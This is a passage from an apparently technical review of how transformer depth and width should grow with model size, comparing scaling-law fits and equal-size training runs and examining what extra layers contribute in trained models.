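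This result depends on the two exponents being equal. If the width term falls as 1/m^a and the depth term as 1/ℓ^b, the same trade-off makes the best depth grow as m^(a/b). Width should grow faster than depth only if b is larger than a, because the benefit of adding layers then shrinks faster. In both Chinchilla fits, b is slightly larger than a, but the error ranges allow them to be equal. If the depth term falls exponentially, the best depth grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the width, as Levine and colleagues predicted. The table shows what each case implies for a thousandfold increase in parameters, using a width exponent of 1 unless another is listed.

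| How the depth term falls | Layers multiply by | Width multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| As 1/ℓ | 10 | 10 |
| As 1/ℓ^1.2, with the fitted width exponent of 0.98 | 7.4 | 12 |
| As 1/ℓ³, the smooth-path rule | 2.7 | 19 |
| Exponentially, by Levine and colleagues' fit from 8 billion parameters | 2.0 | 22 |
| Depth held fixed for comparison | 1 | 32 |

At 8 billion parameters, the formulas of Levine and colleagues and of Liu and Gore give almost the same depth, 56 and 55 layers. At 8 trillion, they differ by a factor of five, with about 112 and 550 layers, so agreement at ordinary sizes gives little assurance about much larger ones.

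If the width exponent is 1, Fahim and Karim's rule corresponds to a depth exponent of about 2.8, which is close to the smooth-path case and far above the Chinchilla estimate of 1.2 ± 0.3. Their advice to favour width would become more plausible if longer training moved language models towards the smooth-path rule, but so far only the toy experiments suggest that it might.

Holding depth fixed looks much worse under Liu and Gore's formula, because the depth term then never shrinks. A 32-layer network would keep a depth error of 0.093 nats at any width. A well-shaped network would match this with about 43 billion parameters, so any well-shaped network larger than that would outperform a 32-layer network of any width. For a 10-layer network, the threshold is only 1.3 billion parameters.

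### Tasks in which the data set the exponents

In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, how quickly depth should grow depends on the data, whereas Liu and Gore claim that the exponents are universal. The network receives a list of examples, each with several inputs and an output, and has to predict the output for a new set of inputs. A linear rule connects inputs to outputs, but it changes from one list to the next, so the network has to infer it from the examples. In the paper's simplified transformer, each layer performs the equivalent of one step of gradient descent on the list.

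One layer is enough for some versions of this task. It can find the rule if the inputs vary equally in all directions and the list is long enough. It can also do so if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, as long as the pattern of variation is the same in every list, because training can then build a correction for that pattern into the weights. But networks of every depth that learn this solution make larger errors when the pattern changes.

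Depth becomes useful when each list has its own randomly rotated pattern, because the network can no longer store a correction and has to learn a general procedure that takes many steps. Suppose the strength of the k-th strongest direction falls as 1/k^ν. A network of width m can represent about m directions, the weakest with a strength of about 1/m^ν. Gradient descent learns strong directions first, and after ℓ steps it has learned those stronger than roughly 1/ℓ. To use its full width, the network therefore needs a depth that grows as m^ν. Depth should grow in proportion to width if ν is 1, but only double when width quadruples if ν is ½.

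The simplified transformer uses linear attention, which cannot concentrate on a few relevant examples as ordinary attention can. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on an easy task and a harder one. The easy task was to copy the output of the example most similar to the new one. A single layer of ordinary attention solved this, while linear attention improved with depth at a rate that depended on the data. The harder task was to average the outputs of the two most similar examples. Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers, but with ordinary attention the part of the loss that depth could remove fell roughly as 1/ℓ for every data pattern tested.

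They could also show where this rule came from. Each layer in their model makes its own prediction from the same list, and the network averages the predictions. The loss is then exactly

C + (A − C)/ℓ,

where A is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction and C measures the error that the layers have in common. Averaging cannot remove C, but it divides the rest by the number of layers. As networks became deeper, A and C settled at constant values, leaving the 1/ℓ rule.

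This supports Liu and Gore's exponent, although the model's design makes averaging almost inevitable. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs when they let the layers update the examples, as a real transformer does, but they have no full theory for that case and tested only this type of task. The result also weakens one argument for depth, because no layer in their basic model depends on another layer's output, so all the layers could run in parallel. If depth in language models helped only through averaging, designers could get much of its benefit from parallel components. But the two groups of layers in the Space Needle example suggest that at least some of the layers' order matters.

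Experiments on small models also give different exponents. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained 152 shapes with between 300,000 and 50 million parameters and found that the best depth grew faster than the best width, as N^0.46 compared with N^0.27. In the particle-physics models in *How to scale your HEP ML models*, by contrast, nearly all the growth went into width. Sun and colleagues' models had a vocabulary of only 256 bytes, which may have limited the value of width in the way Wies and colleagues described. Liu and Gore's formula is for large, well-trained models, so neither study refutes it, but together they show that the best growth rule can vary with the task and setup.

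### Shapes outside the fitted range

The Chinchilla models cluster near the formula's optimal aspect ratio, and their width and depth mostly increase together, so it is hard to tell which of the two reduced the loss. In the Farseer models, which Liu and Gore also studied, depth is exactly proportional to width, so the fit cannot separate c_m from c_ℓ at all. These models confirm that loss falls roughly as 1/N^(1/3) along one line of shapes, but they provide no evidence that this line is the best one.

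The fit's average error is another limit. In the February version it was about 0.4% of the loss, or roughly 0.008 nats for a well-trained model with 8 billion parameters. The predicted difference between 55 and 80 layers is smaller than that, at 0.006 nats. The predicted penalty for 10 layers is much larger, at 0.18 nats, but that shape is far from any in the data. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues tested their formula on held-out runs and found no larger error, but they chose those runs at random, so the shapes were much the same as in the rest of the data.

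Two pairs of networks from earlier studies allow a rough check on more extreme shapes. Kaplan and colleagues reported that a 6-layer network's loss was within 3% of a 48-layer network's, a difference of at most about 0.09 nats if the loss was below 3 nats. Dey and colleagues measured the difference between 32 and 179 layers using their settings for deep networks.

| Pair of shapes | Predicted difference | Measured difference |
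|---|---|---|
| 6 × 4,288 and 48 × 1,600 | 0.29 nats | at most about 0.09 nats |
| 179 × 832 and 32 × 1,984 | 0.19 nats | 0.044 nats |

The formula overstates the penalty at least threefold for the shallow network and more than fourfold for the deep one. Differences in the text and vocabulary, which change the coefficients, may explain part of this, and Kaplan and colleagues' training setup may have hurt their deeper network's performance. But the formula overstates the penalty at both extremes, which suggests that simply adding the width and depth parts is inaccurate there. Liu and Gore expect extra terms involving both width and depth to be small only in large networks, and 6 layers is not many.

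The 10-layer network is therefore probably less than twice as bad as the best shape, and a 32-layer network may stay competitive well beyond 43 billion parameters. Better estimates would need training runs that vary width and depth independently, including shapes too extreme to deploy.

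## Training runs that compare shapes at equal size

The most direct way to compare width with depth is to train networks of different shapes but equal size and see which has the lower loss. Researchers have done this for a decade and reached opposite conclusions. The results depend on the training settings used for each shape, how the layers connect, and which shapes the researchers compare.

### Early results and what became of them

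In image recognition, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) found in *Wide Residual Networks* that a wide 40-layer network with 8.9 million parameters was slightly more accurate than a thin 1,001-layer network with 10.2 million, and trained about eight times as fast. Later work treated this result as evidence against extreme depth, but not as a general rule for scaling networks. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) got better results by increasing width, depth and image resolution together than by increasing any one of them. Bello and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting ResNets* that depth helps more in long training runs where the network might overfit, while width helps more in shorter runs.

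Goyal and colleagues went further in *Non-deep Networks* (2021). Their network, ParNet, has only 12 layers, arranged in parallel branches, and classified over 80% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test. But it needed many more parameters than deeper networks of similar accuracy. In the same year, Wightman and colleagues raised the accuracy of an ordinary 50-layer network to 80.4% in *ResNet strikes back*, just by training it better. ParNet shows that 12 layers are enough to classify images well, but not that so shallow a design makes the best use of its parameters.

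Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a language model's shape hardly matters. The CompleteP experiments have since shown that a standard training setup puts deep networks at a disadvantage, so the comparison was less neutral than it seemed. *Scale Efficiently* (Tay and colleagues, 2021) recommended adding layers before adding width. Its deeper, narrower versions of Google's T5 matched a standard version that had about twice as many parameters. But Tay and colleagues judged the models mainly by how well they performed after further training on specific tasks, where shape mattered more than it did for the pretraining loss. Their advice can therefore be right even if deeper models predict text no better.

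### Thirty models and a critical depth

Fahim and Karim trained 30 transformers on SlimPajama, a large collection of web text. The 18 smaller models had between 27 and 609 million parameters and were each trained on 6.4 billion tokens. (The abstract gives 17 million as the smallest size, but no model that small appears in the results.) The other 12 had roughly 1, 3 or 7 billion parameters and were trained on up to 140 billion tokens.

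Their main evidence for a critical depth at small scale is a series of models with a width of 512:

| Layers | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58 million | 3.945 |
| 4 | 64 million | 3.793 |
| 8 | 77 million | 3.543 |
| 12 | 90 million | 3.473 |
| 16 | 102 million | 3.435 |
| 24 | 127 million | 3.468 |
| 32 | 153 million | 3.441 |

The 24-layer model has a higher loss than the 16-layer one, despite having 25% more parameters. But the 32-layer model has a lower loss than the 24-layer one, which contradicts the formula. In the formula, each layer beyond the critical depth adds the same penalty while the benefit of extra parameters keeps shrinking, so once the loss starts to rise with depth, it has to keep rising. Either the formula is wrong or differences of about 0.03 nats are within the noise of these experiments. Either way, the 24-layer result is weak evidence that extra layers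 do harm.

Other results from the small models favour depth. With about 128 million parameters, 24 layers of width 512 reached a loss of 3.468, against 3.542 for 2 layers of width 1,024. With a little over 200 million, 8 layers of width 1,024 reached 3.406, against 3.558 for 2 layers of width 1,536. Widening the 2-layer network from 1,024 to 1,536 increased its parameters by 65% but raised the loss by 0.016 nats. Fahim and Karim report that extra width never raises the loss, but they checked only the 16-layer models.

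The larger models compare shapes of roughly equal size:

| About 1 billion parameters | Loss | About 3 billion parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 2,560 | 2.847 | 16 × 3,840 | 2.553 |
| 24 × 1,792 | 2.821 | 24 × 3,072 | 2.534 |
| 48 × 1,280 | 2.839 | 40 × 2,432 | 2.519 |
| 64 × 1,152 | 2.897 | 56 × 2,176 | 2.585 |
| 80 × 1,024 | 2.978 | 72 × 1,792 | 2.681 |

At both sizes, the loss changes little across a broad middle range of depths and rises steeply for the deepest shapes. At 1 billion parameters, shapes with 12 to 48 layers have a loss within 0.03 nats of the best.

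These runs do not support the proposed growth rule, in which the best depth grows as compute to the power 0.12 and the best width as compute to the power 0.34. From 1 to 3 billion parameters, the best depth rose by 67% and the best width by 36%. The grid is too coarse to prove that depth should grow faster than width, but it gives no sign that width should grow faster. At 7 billion parameters, Fahim and Karim trained only two shapes, so those runs cannot identify the best depth.

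Their fitted formula accounts for 92% of the variation in loss across the 30 models, but most of that variation comes from size. Its typical error is 0.113 nats, which is larger than most of the differences between shapes. The exponent describing how much extra parameters help has a 95% confidence interval of −0.21 to 0.65, so the fit alone does not show even that larger models do better.

### The comparison at 7 billion parameters

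Fahim and Karim put most emphasis on a comparison in which a 32-layer network of width 4,096 reached a loss of 2.298 and a 64-layer network reached 2.417. They describe the deep network in one place as having a width of 2,816 and 6.38 billion parameters, and in another as having a width of 2,896 and 7.08 billion. The layers and both vocabulary tables do add up to about 6.4 billion parameters at the first width, but to only 6.7 billion at the second. The training log also lists a width of 2,816. So the deep network probably had about 7% fewer parameters than the wide one, which undermines the claim that it did worse despite being larger. The difference in size explains little of the gap, though, because under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, 7% fewer parameters would raise the loss by about 0.013 nats, roughly a tenth of the 0.119 observed.

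The learning rate could explain more. Every model used the same peak rate, 0.0003, and the only test of other rates used a 16-layer network:

| Peak learning rate | Loss with 16 layers |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.11 |
| 0.0003 | 3.05 |
| 0.0006 | 3.15 |

Doubling the learning rate raised this network's loss by 0.10 nats, nearly as much as the gap at 7 billion parameters. If the best rate for the 64-layer network was half the one it got, the wrong setting could account for most of its deficit. Fahim and Karim did not tune that network, so its best rate is unknown. They list the batch size, the amount of text in each training step, as 262,144 tokens, but 67,026 steps of that size make only 17.6 billion tokens. Reaching 140 billion would have required batches eight times as large. The best learning rate usually depends on the batch size, so a rate chosen for one of these sizes may not suit the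 other.

Each shape also had only one random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The standard errors for the two large runs, 0.006 and 0.008 nats, measure how much the loss fluctuated near the end of each run, but not how much it varies between seeds. A gap of 0.12 nats is probably too large to be due to chance, but the 0.03-nat differences among the small models could be.

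The two networks have aspect ratios of 128 and 44. Liu and Gore's formula puts both on the flat part of the curve and predicts that the deeper one will do only 0.004 nats better. The formula describes well-tuned models, so the large measured gap suggests that something besides shape hurt the 64-layer network's performance.

McLeish and colleagues trained the *Gemstones* models, which have up to 2 billion parameters, partly to find out how much conclusions about shape depend on the experiment's design. They repeated runs with different learning rates and different endings to the training schedule, and found that the recommended shapes were very sensitive to such choices. Fahim and Karim ran no comparable checks across shapes.

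### How deep is too deep?

Fahim and Karim's explanation for their results is that gradients weaken on their way back from the output, so the early layers of a deep network hardly learn. They define the critical depth as the number of layers over which the gradient falls to about 37% of its value at the last layer. Their measurements on networks between 256 and 1,536 wide fit a power law closely:

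layers = 2.06 × m^0.44,

where m is the width. But when they judge existing models, they use a different rule, 2.43 × ln m, with a constant fitted to the losses instead of the gradients. A logarithm describes the gradient measurements much less well, explaining 60% of the variation against 98% for the power law.

The conclusion depends on which rule is used for the limit, so the table compares three versions. The middle one keeps the power law's exponent but starts from the critical depth inferred from the losses, about 15 layers at a width of 512.

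| Network | Actual layers | Logarithmic rule | Power law from 15 layers | Power law fitted to gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at 1 billion | 24 | 18 | 26 | 56 |
| Best at 3 billion | 40 | 19 | 30 | 64 |
| Better at 7 billion | 32 | 20 | 37 | 80 |
| Worse at 7 billion | 64 | 19 | 32 | 68 |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 23 | 61 | 130 |
| PaLM | 118 | 24 | 73 | 155 |

Fahim and Karim report that GPT-3 is more than four times too deep, a figure that comes from the logarithmic rule. It is only 1.6 times too deep under the middle rule, and not too deep under the power law fitted to the gradients. The logarithmic rule fails on their own data, since the best model at each of the three larger sizes has more layers than it allows. The fitted power law also fails, because it puts the 64-layer network within the limit and so does not account for why that network did badly.

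Another problem with the explanation is that Fahim and Karim trained their models with AdamW, a version of Adam whose steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient. An early layer with a weak gradient can therefore still learn at a normal pace, as long as the gradient isn't mostly noise. Their mathematical argument also doesn't show that gradients decay, because the inequality it starts from only limits how much they can grow as they pass back through the network.

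The designs they recommend are also larger than stated. They suggest rebuilding GPT-3 with 24 layers of width 28,000 at a similar parameter count, but that network would have about 226 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. For a 10-trillion-parameter model, they suggest 60 to 80 layers of width 300,000, which would have 65 to 86 trillion parameters.

The results are still evidence that very deep, narrow transformers do worse when trained in a standard way with untuned settings. They don't establish a general limit on depth, and they provide little evidence about extremely wide models. The widest shapes Fahim and Karim trained above a billion parameters have aspect ratios of 213 and 240, and both did slightly worse than moderately deep ones.

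### Small models that point in opposite directions

Two studies from 2026 trained models of similar size and found opposite growth rules. For the jet classifiers in *How to scale your HEP ML models*, the best aspect ratio grew roughly as √N, which amounts to a constant depth. Writing the aspect ratio as a, so that m = aℓ, turns the usual parameter count into

N ≈ 12 × a² × ℓ³.

If a grows as √N, then a² grows in proportion to N, and ℓ stays constant. A model with ten times as many parameters would be about 3.2 times as wide and no deeper.

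This study has the most careful tuning of any that favour width. The researchers used rules from the CompleteP family to transfer settings between shapes, then checked the result on networks of seven widths and five depths. The best learning rate did not change with width, but it still fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of depth, so they added a correction. They also found that the best learning rate and batch size change with the length of training, so a researcher who tunes on short runs and keeps the settings for long ones can mistake the effect of bad settings for the effect of scale. When comparing aspect ratios, they gave every network its own predicted best learning rate and batch size.

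Since tuning has been largely ruled out, the task is the most likely reason that extra depth helped so little. A jet contains about 43 particles on average, and the network has to sort it into one of a few classes. The task may need only a few dependent steps, whatever the size of the model. Text is longer and more varied, so a constant best depth for jets is no reason to expect one for language.

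In the small language models of Sun and colleagues, the best depth grew faster than the best width. They worked at twelve sizes and adjusted the feed-forward part of each network so that the parameter counts within a size matched to within 0.5%. The shape with the lowest loss had 6 layers at 0.3 million parameters, 20 at 10 million, 32 at 30 million and 40 at 50 million. Their fitted curve is

ℓ = 5.3 × (N in millions)^0.46.

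Extended to 8 billion parameters, the curve would give about 330 layers of width 1,400. That shape is far outside the range any study of large models supports, which shows the risk of extrapolating from small models.

The models' vocabulary of 256 bytes puts wide networks at a disadvantage. At 50 million parameters, a 40-layer model has a width of roughly 320 by the usual formula, while a 10-layer model would have a width of about 650, far beyond the point where Wies and colleagues found that extra width stops helping. Each attention head, the unit that compares tokens, used only four numbers, compared with 32 in the particle-physics models. Sun and colleagues did not tune the settings for each depth or match the total training compute, and they do not present their curve as a rule for large models.

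Accounting for shape also improved their predictions only modestly. When they predicted the losses of all the models of one size from the rest, the typical error was 0.070 with a formula that included depth and 0.084 with one that used size alone. They propose that networks with better shapes react less strongly to small internal errors. From 10 million parameters upward, the shapes with lower loss were less sensitive to small changes in their input, with correlations of at least 0.95 at each size. At 1 and 1.6 million parameters, the relationship disappeared or slightly reversed. The correlations don't show whether lower sensitivity causes lower loss or the reverse.

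### Changing the residual path

All the language models described so far use nearly the same residual connection, in which each layer adds its output to one running vector. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the best shape depends on this choice. It compared ten versions of the transformer that differ mainly in how information passes between layers. At about 400 million parameters, the shapes ranged from 16 layers of width 1,216 to 70 layers of width 640 (aspect ratios of 76 and 9). Each model trained on about 8 billion tokens of educational web text.

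Two of the designs responded to depth very differently from the standard one:

- **Attention residuals.** Each layer takes a weighted average of the outputs of all earlier layers, with weights that depend on the content. A late layer can therefore pick out an early result directly instead of finding it in a sum of everything since.
- **Hyper-connections.** The network carries four parallel streams instead of one, and learns how each layer should read from them, write to them and mix them.

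| Residual path | 16 layers × 1,216 | 32 layers × 896 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 | +0.023 |
| Attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | −0.033 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | −0.030 |

The loss rose steadily with the standard path as the networks became deeper and narrower, but with either of the new paths it kept falling up to 70 layers. The new designs also did better on science and mathematics questions as they became deeper.

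Learning-rate tuning is unlikely to explain the difference. Wang and colleagues tried four learning rates for each design across the different shapes, and within each design the same rate worked best for every shape. The rates were at least a factor of two apart, so this rules out a badly wrong setting but not small shifts in the best rate. Moderately wide shapes therefore keep a small advantage in standard transformers of this size, even with a suitable learning rate.

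Comparing networks with equal total parameters slightly favors deep ones, because narrower networks have smaller vocabulary tables and so have more parameters left for their layers. The 70-layer network has 345 million parameters in its layers, while the 16-layer one has 284 million. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second series in which every network had about 300 million parameters in its layers. The new designs still improved with depth, even though total size fell from 425 million parameters in the shallowest network to 354 million in the 84-layer one.

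Deeper networks need more computation even at equal size. According to the paper's formula for computation in a forward pass, the standard 32-layer network needs about 7% more per token than the 16-layer one on texts of the length used in training, and the 70-layer network needs about 22% more. This extra computation probably explains only part of the improvement, since the standard design also used more computation as it got deeper but performed worse.

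Methods that only make deep networks trainable did not have this effect. DeepNorm, for example, can stabilise transformers with thousands of layers, yet models trained with it did not consistently benefit from deeper shapes. This bears on Fahim and Karim's suggestion that stabilising methods might raise the critical depth, because a network can train smoothly at great depth and still gain little from the extra layers.

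The memory-saving or more stable versions of the new designs also lost the benefit of depth. One version of attention residuals saves memory by storing the sums of eight blocks of layers instead of every layer's output. It did best at 20 layers, with a loss of 2.715, compared with 2.730 at 32 layers. Wang and colleagues found a likely reason. Until the first block is complete, the network gives almost no weight to its layers' recent outputs and relies on the original token vectors instead. This wastes the first eight layers of the 32-layer network. A stabilised version of hyper-connections did best at 24 layers, probably because its rules for mixing the streams make them too similar. So the advantage of deep shapes depends on details that developers may give up for speed or stability.

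### Whether the effect survives at larger sizes

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison at about 1.6 billion parameters with three shapes: 28 layers of width 2,048, 40 of width 1,728 and 54 of width 1,504. Attention residuals still improved with depth. Hyper-connections no longer showed a clear gain, and one run at 500 million parameters had already failed because its gradients exploded. Wang and colleagues think hyper-connections need finer tuning as models grow. At 1.6 billion parameters, they did no tuning and used a learning rate of 0.0005 for every design and shape.

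*Depth Memory* partly checks that choice. In its tests with a 28-layer model of nearly the same size, doubling the learning rate to 0.001 lowered the loss by 0.006 to 0.009 nats for all four designs tested, so the lower rate was not far off for the shallowest shape. Nobody has made the same check for the 40- and 54-layer models.

The paper introduces another residual path, linear depth memory, which keeps the ordinary stream and adds a small store beside it. After each layer, the network writes the layer's output to the store under a learned address. Before the next layer, it retrieves whatever matches a learned query and adds it to that layer's input. The store has a fixed size, so the network continually adjusts its contents to reproduce the earlier outputs as accurately as possible.

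The researchers trained this design on the same shapes, data and learning rates as Wang and colleagues. At 1.6 billion parameters, it had a lower loss than the standard path, attention residuals and hyper-connections at all three shapes, and its loss fell with each increase in depth from 28 to 54 layers. At 400 million parameters, it did best at moderate aspect ratios, and its loss rose again at 70 layers. Larger models may be able to use more depth, but the evidence comes from one design, three shapes and a learning rate not tuned for it. The deepest of the three shapes has an aspect ratio of 28, which is not extreme, so the best shape could be close to that one or deeper still.

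Changing the residual path can matter more than changing the shape. In a separate, tuned comparison on 100 billion tokens, linear depth memory lowered the loss of a 28-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2.250 to 2.214 while adding only about 1% more parameters. This improvement of 0.036 nats is larger than the 0.023 increase in loss when the standard 400-million-parameter model went from 16 to 32 layers. However, removing either half of the ordinary residual connection made the network worse than a standard transformer, so linear depth memory can supplement that connection but not replace it.

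### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Parameters | Tuning for each shape | Best shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Up to about 1.5 billion | No | Shape hardly matters |
| *Gemstones* | Up to 2 billion | Learning rate adjusted by a rule | Depends on which runs enter the fit |
| Fahim and Karim | 27 million to 6.9 billion | No; one learning rate and one seed | Moderately wide, with 24 to 40 layers above a billion parameters |
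| Sun and colleagues | 0.3 to 50 million | No | Depth grows faster than width |
| *How to scale your HEP ML models* | 10 to 100 million | Yes, by tested rules | Width grows and depth stays constant |
| Wang and colleagues, standard path | 400 million | Yes | 16 layers, the widest shape tested |
| Wang and colleagues, attention residuals | 200 million to 1.6 billion | Yes at 400 million, no at 1.6 billion | The deepest shapes tested |
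| *Depth Memory* | 400 million and 1.6 billion | No; rates from Wang and colleagues | Moderate at 400 million, 54 layers at 1.6 billion |

The size of the penalty for depth depends mainly on tuning. In Fahim and Karim's untuned experiment, reducing the aspect ratio from 128 to 44 raised the loss by 0.12 nats. With tuned learning rates and the standard path, Wang and colleagues found an increase of 0.02 nats when going from 76 to 28. The 179-layer network in the CompleteP experiments, with an aspect ratio below 5, had a penalty of only 0.04 nats. The sizes and data differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the untuned experiment found by far the largest penalty for a fairly mild change of shape.

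Changing the residual path can reverse whether deeper networks do better than shallower ones. When Wang and colleagues changed it and kept the data, size and shapes the same, deeper networks went from slightly worse to clearly better. This is stronger evidence than any comparison between separate studies, because hardly anything else changed. Findings about standard transformers therefore need not hold for newer ones, some of which already use modified residual paths. Wang and colleagues list Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 as examples.

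The small models probably follow opposite growth rules because their training data differ. Jets are short and may need few steps, which favours a constant depth, while a vocabulary of 256 bytes limits the benefit of extra width. Neither condition applies to an ordinary language model, whose vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

Even the wide networks in most of these experiments are only modestly wide. Wang and colleagues' widest shape has an aspect ratio of 76, and the wide shape that performed best at 7 billion parameters has a ratio of 128. A 10-layer model with 8 billion parameters would have a ratio of about 800. The closest case with at least a billion parameters is Kaplan and colleagues' 6-layer network, which has about 1.3 billion parameters and a ratio of about 715. It did nearly as well as a much deeper network, but the comparison used the standard training setup, which puts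 deep networks at a disadvantage.

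## What the extra layers do in trained models

Two models with the same loss can have different abilities, so some researchers have compared the abilities of deep and shallow models directly. Others have examined what each layer of a trained model contributes, and often find that the later layers contribute surprisingly little. Layers can contribute little for several reasons, so this finding doesn't necessarily mean that width should replace depth.

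### Combining familiar words in new ways

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether deeper models are better at compositional generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model might see "hedgehog" only as a subject during training and then have to interpret it as an object. They trained transformers of three fixed sizes on about 131 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned (further trained) the models on four tasks, such as translating English into logical formulas and turning active sentences into passive ones.

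| Parameters | Layers in the model with the lowest loss | Extra loss with a single layer |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 5 | 0.46 nats |
| 134 million | 12 | 0.62 nats |
| 374 million | 24 | 0.69 nats |

Larger models could make use of more layers, but the benefit of each added layer shrank quickly. Going from one layer to two lowered the loss sharply, and going from two to four lowered it much less. Accuracy levelled off even earlier. At every model size, it stopped rising after four to six layers on one of the translation tasks and after two to four on two others.

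Petty and colleagues tested whether deeper models do better on these tasks only because they predict text better. They took partly trained copies of the deeper models from the point where their loss matched that of a fully trained shallower one. After fine-tuning, the deeper models still generalized better, up to about six layers. Depth therefore adds something that the loss doesn't capture, although this check used a single run for each condition. Even the deepest models mostly failed when the sentence structure was new, for instance when clauses were nested more deeply than in training, although one would expect depth to help most in these cases.

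Petty and colleagues also varied width in an unusual way, offsetting the parameters added by extra layers by reducing the number of neurons inside the feed-forward parts while keeping the width of the stream constant. Loss began to rise once the feed-forward parts became narrower than the stream, so the worse performance at great depth may be due to badly proportioned layers. They recommend shallower models than usual, because a model's running time grows in proportion to its depth while the benefit levels off.

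### Arithmetic that needs a plan

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) make a stronger case for depth in *Physics of Language Models*, part of a series of controlled experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and others. They generated school-style word problems in which each quantity depends on others. For example, the number of backpacks in one classroom might depend on the numbers in two other classrooms. The sentences come in random order, and many of the quantities are irrelevant to the question. The harder set has over 90 trillion solution patterns, so a small model can't memorise them. The models were trained on problems with up to 21 operations, then tested on problems with up to 32.

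Ye and colleagues compared models of five depths at two sizes. The usual formula gives the smaller models 79 to 88 million parameters in their layers and the larger ones 166 to 177 million. The accuracies are averages over easy and hard problems.

| Layers | Width, smaller models | Accuracy | Width, larger models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,344 | 72.2% | 1,920 | 68.6% |
| 8 | 960 | 90.3% | 1,344 | 91.3% |
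| 12 | 768 | 91.9% | 1,088 | 92.1% |
| 16 | 640 | 92.5% | 960 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 576 | 94.0% | 832 | 94.7% |

Doubling the size of the 4-layer network by widening it did not help. The gap between deep and shallow networks was largest on the longest problems. On one set of 32-operation problems, the 20-layer network of width 576 solved 87.4%, while the 4-layer network of width 1,920, which had more than twice the parameters, solved 27.3%. But most of the improvement came from going from 4 to 8 layers. The result is strong evidence against very shallow networks, but little evidence about whether a large model needs 30 layers or 60.

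Depth mattered even though the models wrote out their solutions step by step. The solutions in the training data contain only the necessary steps, so a model has to work out which quantities are necessary before it writes anything. Ye and colleagues trained probes (simple readouts of a layer's vectors) to detect whether the model had identified a quantity as necessary. Probes on early layers were accurate for quantities close to the question, but detecting those several links away required later layers. The model therefore seems to trace the dependencies backwards, layer by layer. A layer may handle more than one link, so the number of links doesn't give a minimum number of layers. Ye and colleagues point out that a model would need less depth if the solutions in its training data included this planning.

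They add that mathematical reasoning is only a tiny part of ordinary training text, which may be why Kaplan and colleagues found that shape had so little effect on the loss.

### Very deep controllers and looped layers

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, usually with networks of only two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) used up to 1,024. Its agents controlled simulated bodies that had to move or handle objects to reach a commanded goal, and they learned without demonstrations or rewards. Greater depth improved performance between 2 and 50 times, and deeper networks learned different kinds of behaviour. These gains show that hundreds of layers can be useful outside language, but extra layers also add parameters, so the gains alone don't prove that depth is better than width at equal size. Depth might be more valuable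 to these agents than to language models, because the agents don't write out their reasoning between actions.

Another way to add depth is to run the same layers several times, which adds sequential steps without adding parameters. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues proposed a language model that loops its layers to reason in its residual stream instead of in written text.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts compared MoEUT, an earlier looped design, with a standard transformer of 244 million parameters. They trained both on arithmetic and tested them on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training.

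| What the model learned to predict | Standard transformer | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 41% | 36% |
| Answers only | 48% | 63% |

The loop helped only when the models did not have to predict the questions, which are mostly random. Csordás and colleagues suspect that predicting unpredictable text uses layers that could help compute the answer. Ordinary language models have to predict all of their text, so a looped one may gain less from its extra steps.

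### Do wide networks memorise?

The essayist Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests that wide networks tend to memorise, while deep, narrow ones are better at learning algorithms. This is part of a proposal, which Gwern labels "unlikely", to train a "skinny" network of perhaps 100 trillion parameters on a small amount of varied text. High learning rates would push the network out of solutions based on memorisation until it found more general ones.

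The idea draws on grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described in *Grokking*. They trained small networks on simple arithmetic-like tables. Some networks fitted their training examples early but did no better than chance on new ones until much later in training, when they learned to answer the new ones perfectly.

*Deep Grokking* (Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi, 2024), which Gwern cites for the advantage of depth, doesn't support that claim. Fan and colleagues trained networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers to recognize handwritten digits. Every layer had a width of 400, so they never compared a wide network with a narrow one. Deeper networks were more prone to grokking, but this means that they took longer to generalize. With 5,000 training images, accuracy on both the training images and new ones rose later in deeper networks. With 7,000, the 4-layer network generalized without a noticeable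 delay, while the 8- and 12-layer networks improved in two separate stages. Fan and colleagues conclude that the features learned by the deeper layers did not help much with generalization. They started with unusually large weights to produce grokking, so normal training may behave differently.

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) found that depth had an irregular effect. They trained networks on 20% of the possible pairs of numbers to add the two and give the remainder after division by 97. Four out of five runs generalized with 2 layers, none did with 4, and three out of five did with 8. But the 8-layer networks also had residual connections and were twice as wide, so depth was not the only difference. In another experiment, 4-layer networks generalized in all five runs when they had twice the width, a higher learning rate and weaker weight decay. Training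 settings seem to matter more here than shape, and the extra width didn't leave these 4-layer networks stuck memorising.

Ye and colleagues' word problems are better evidence for what Gwern claims about algorithms, because the wide, shallow networks failed at long calculations. But those networks couldn't have memorised the answers either. Ye and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model's capacity to store facts depended only on its size, even with just two layers. If that is right, a wide network is worse at some kinds of reasoning than a deep one with the same number of parameters, but doesn't memorise more.

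### Skipping layers in a trained model

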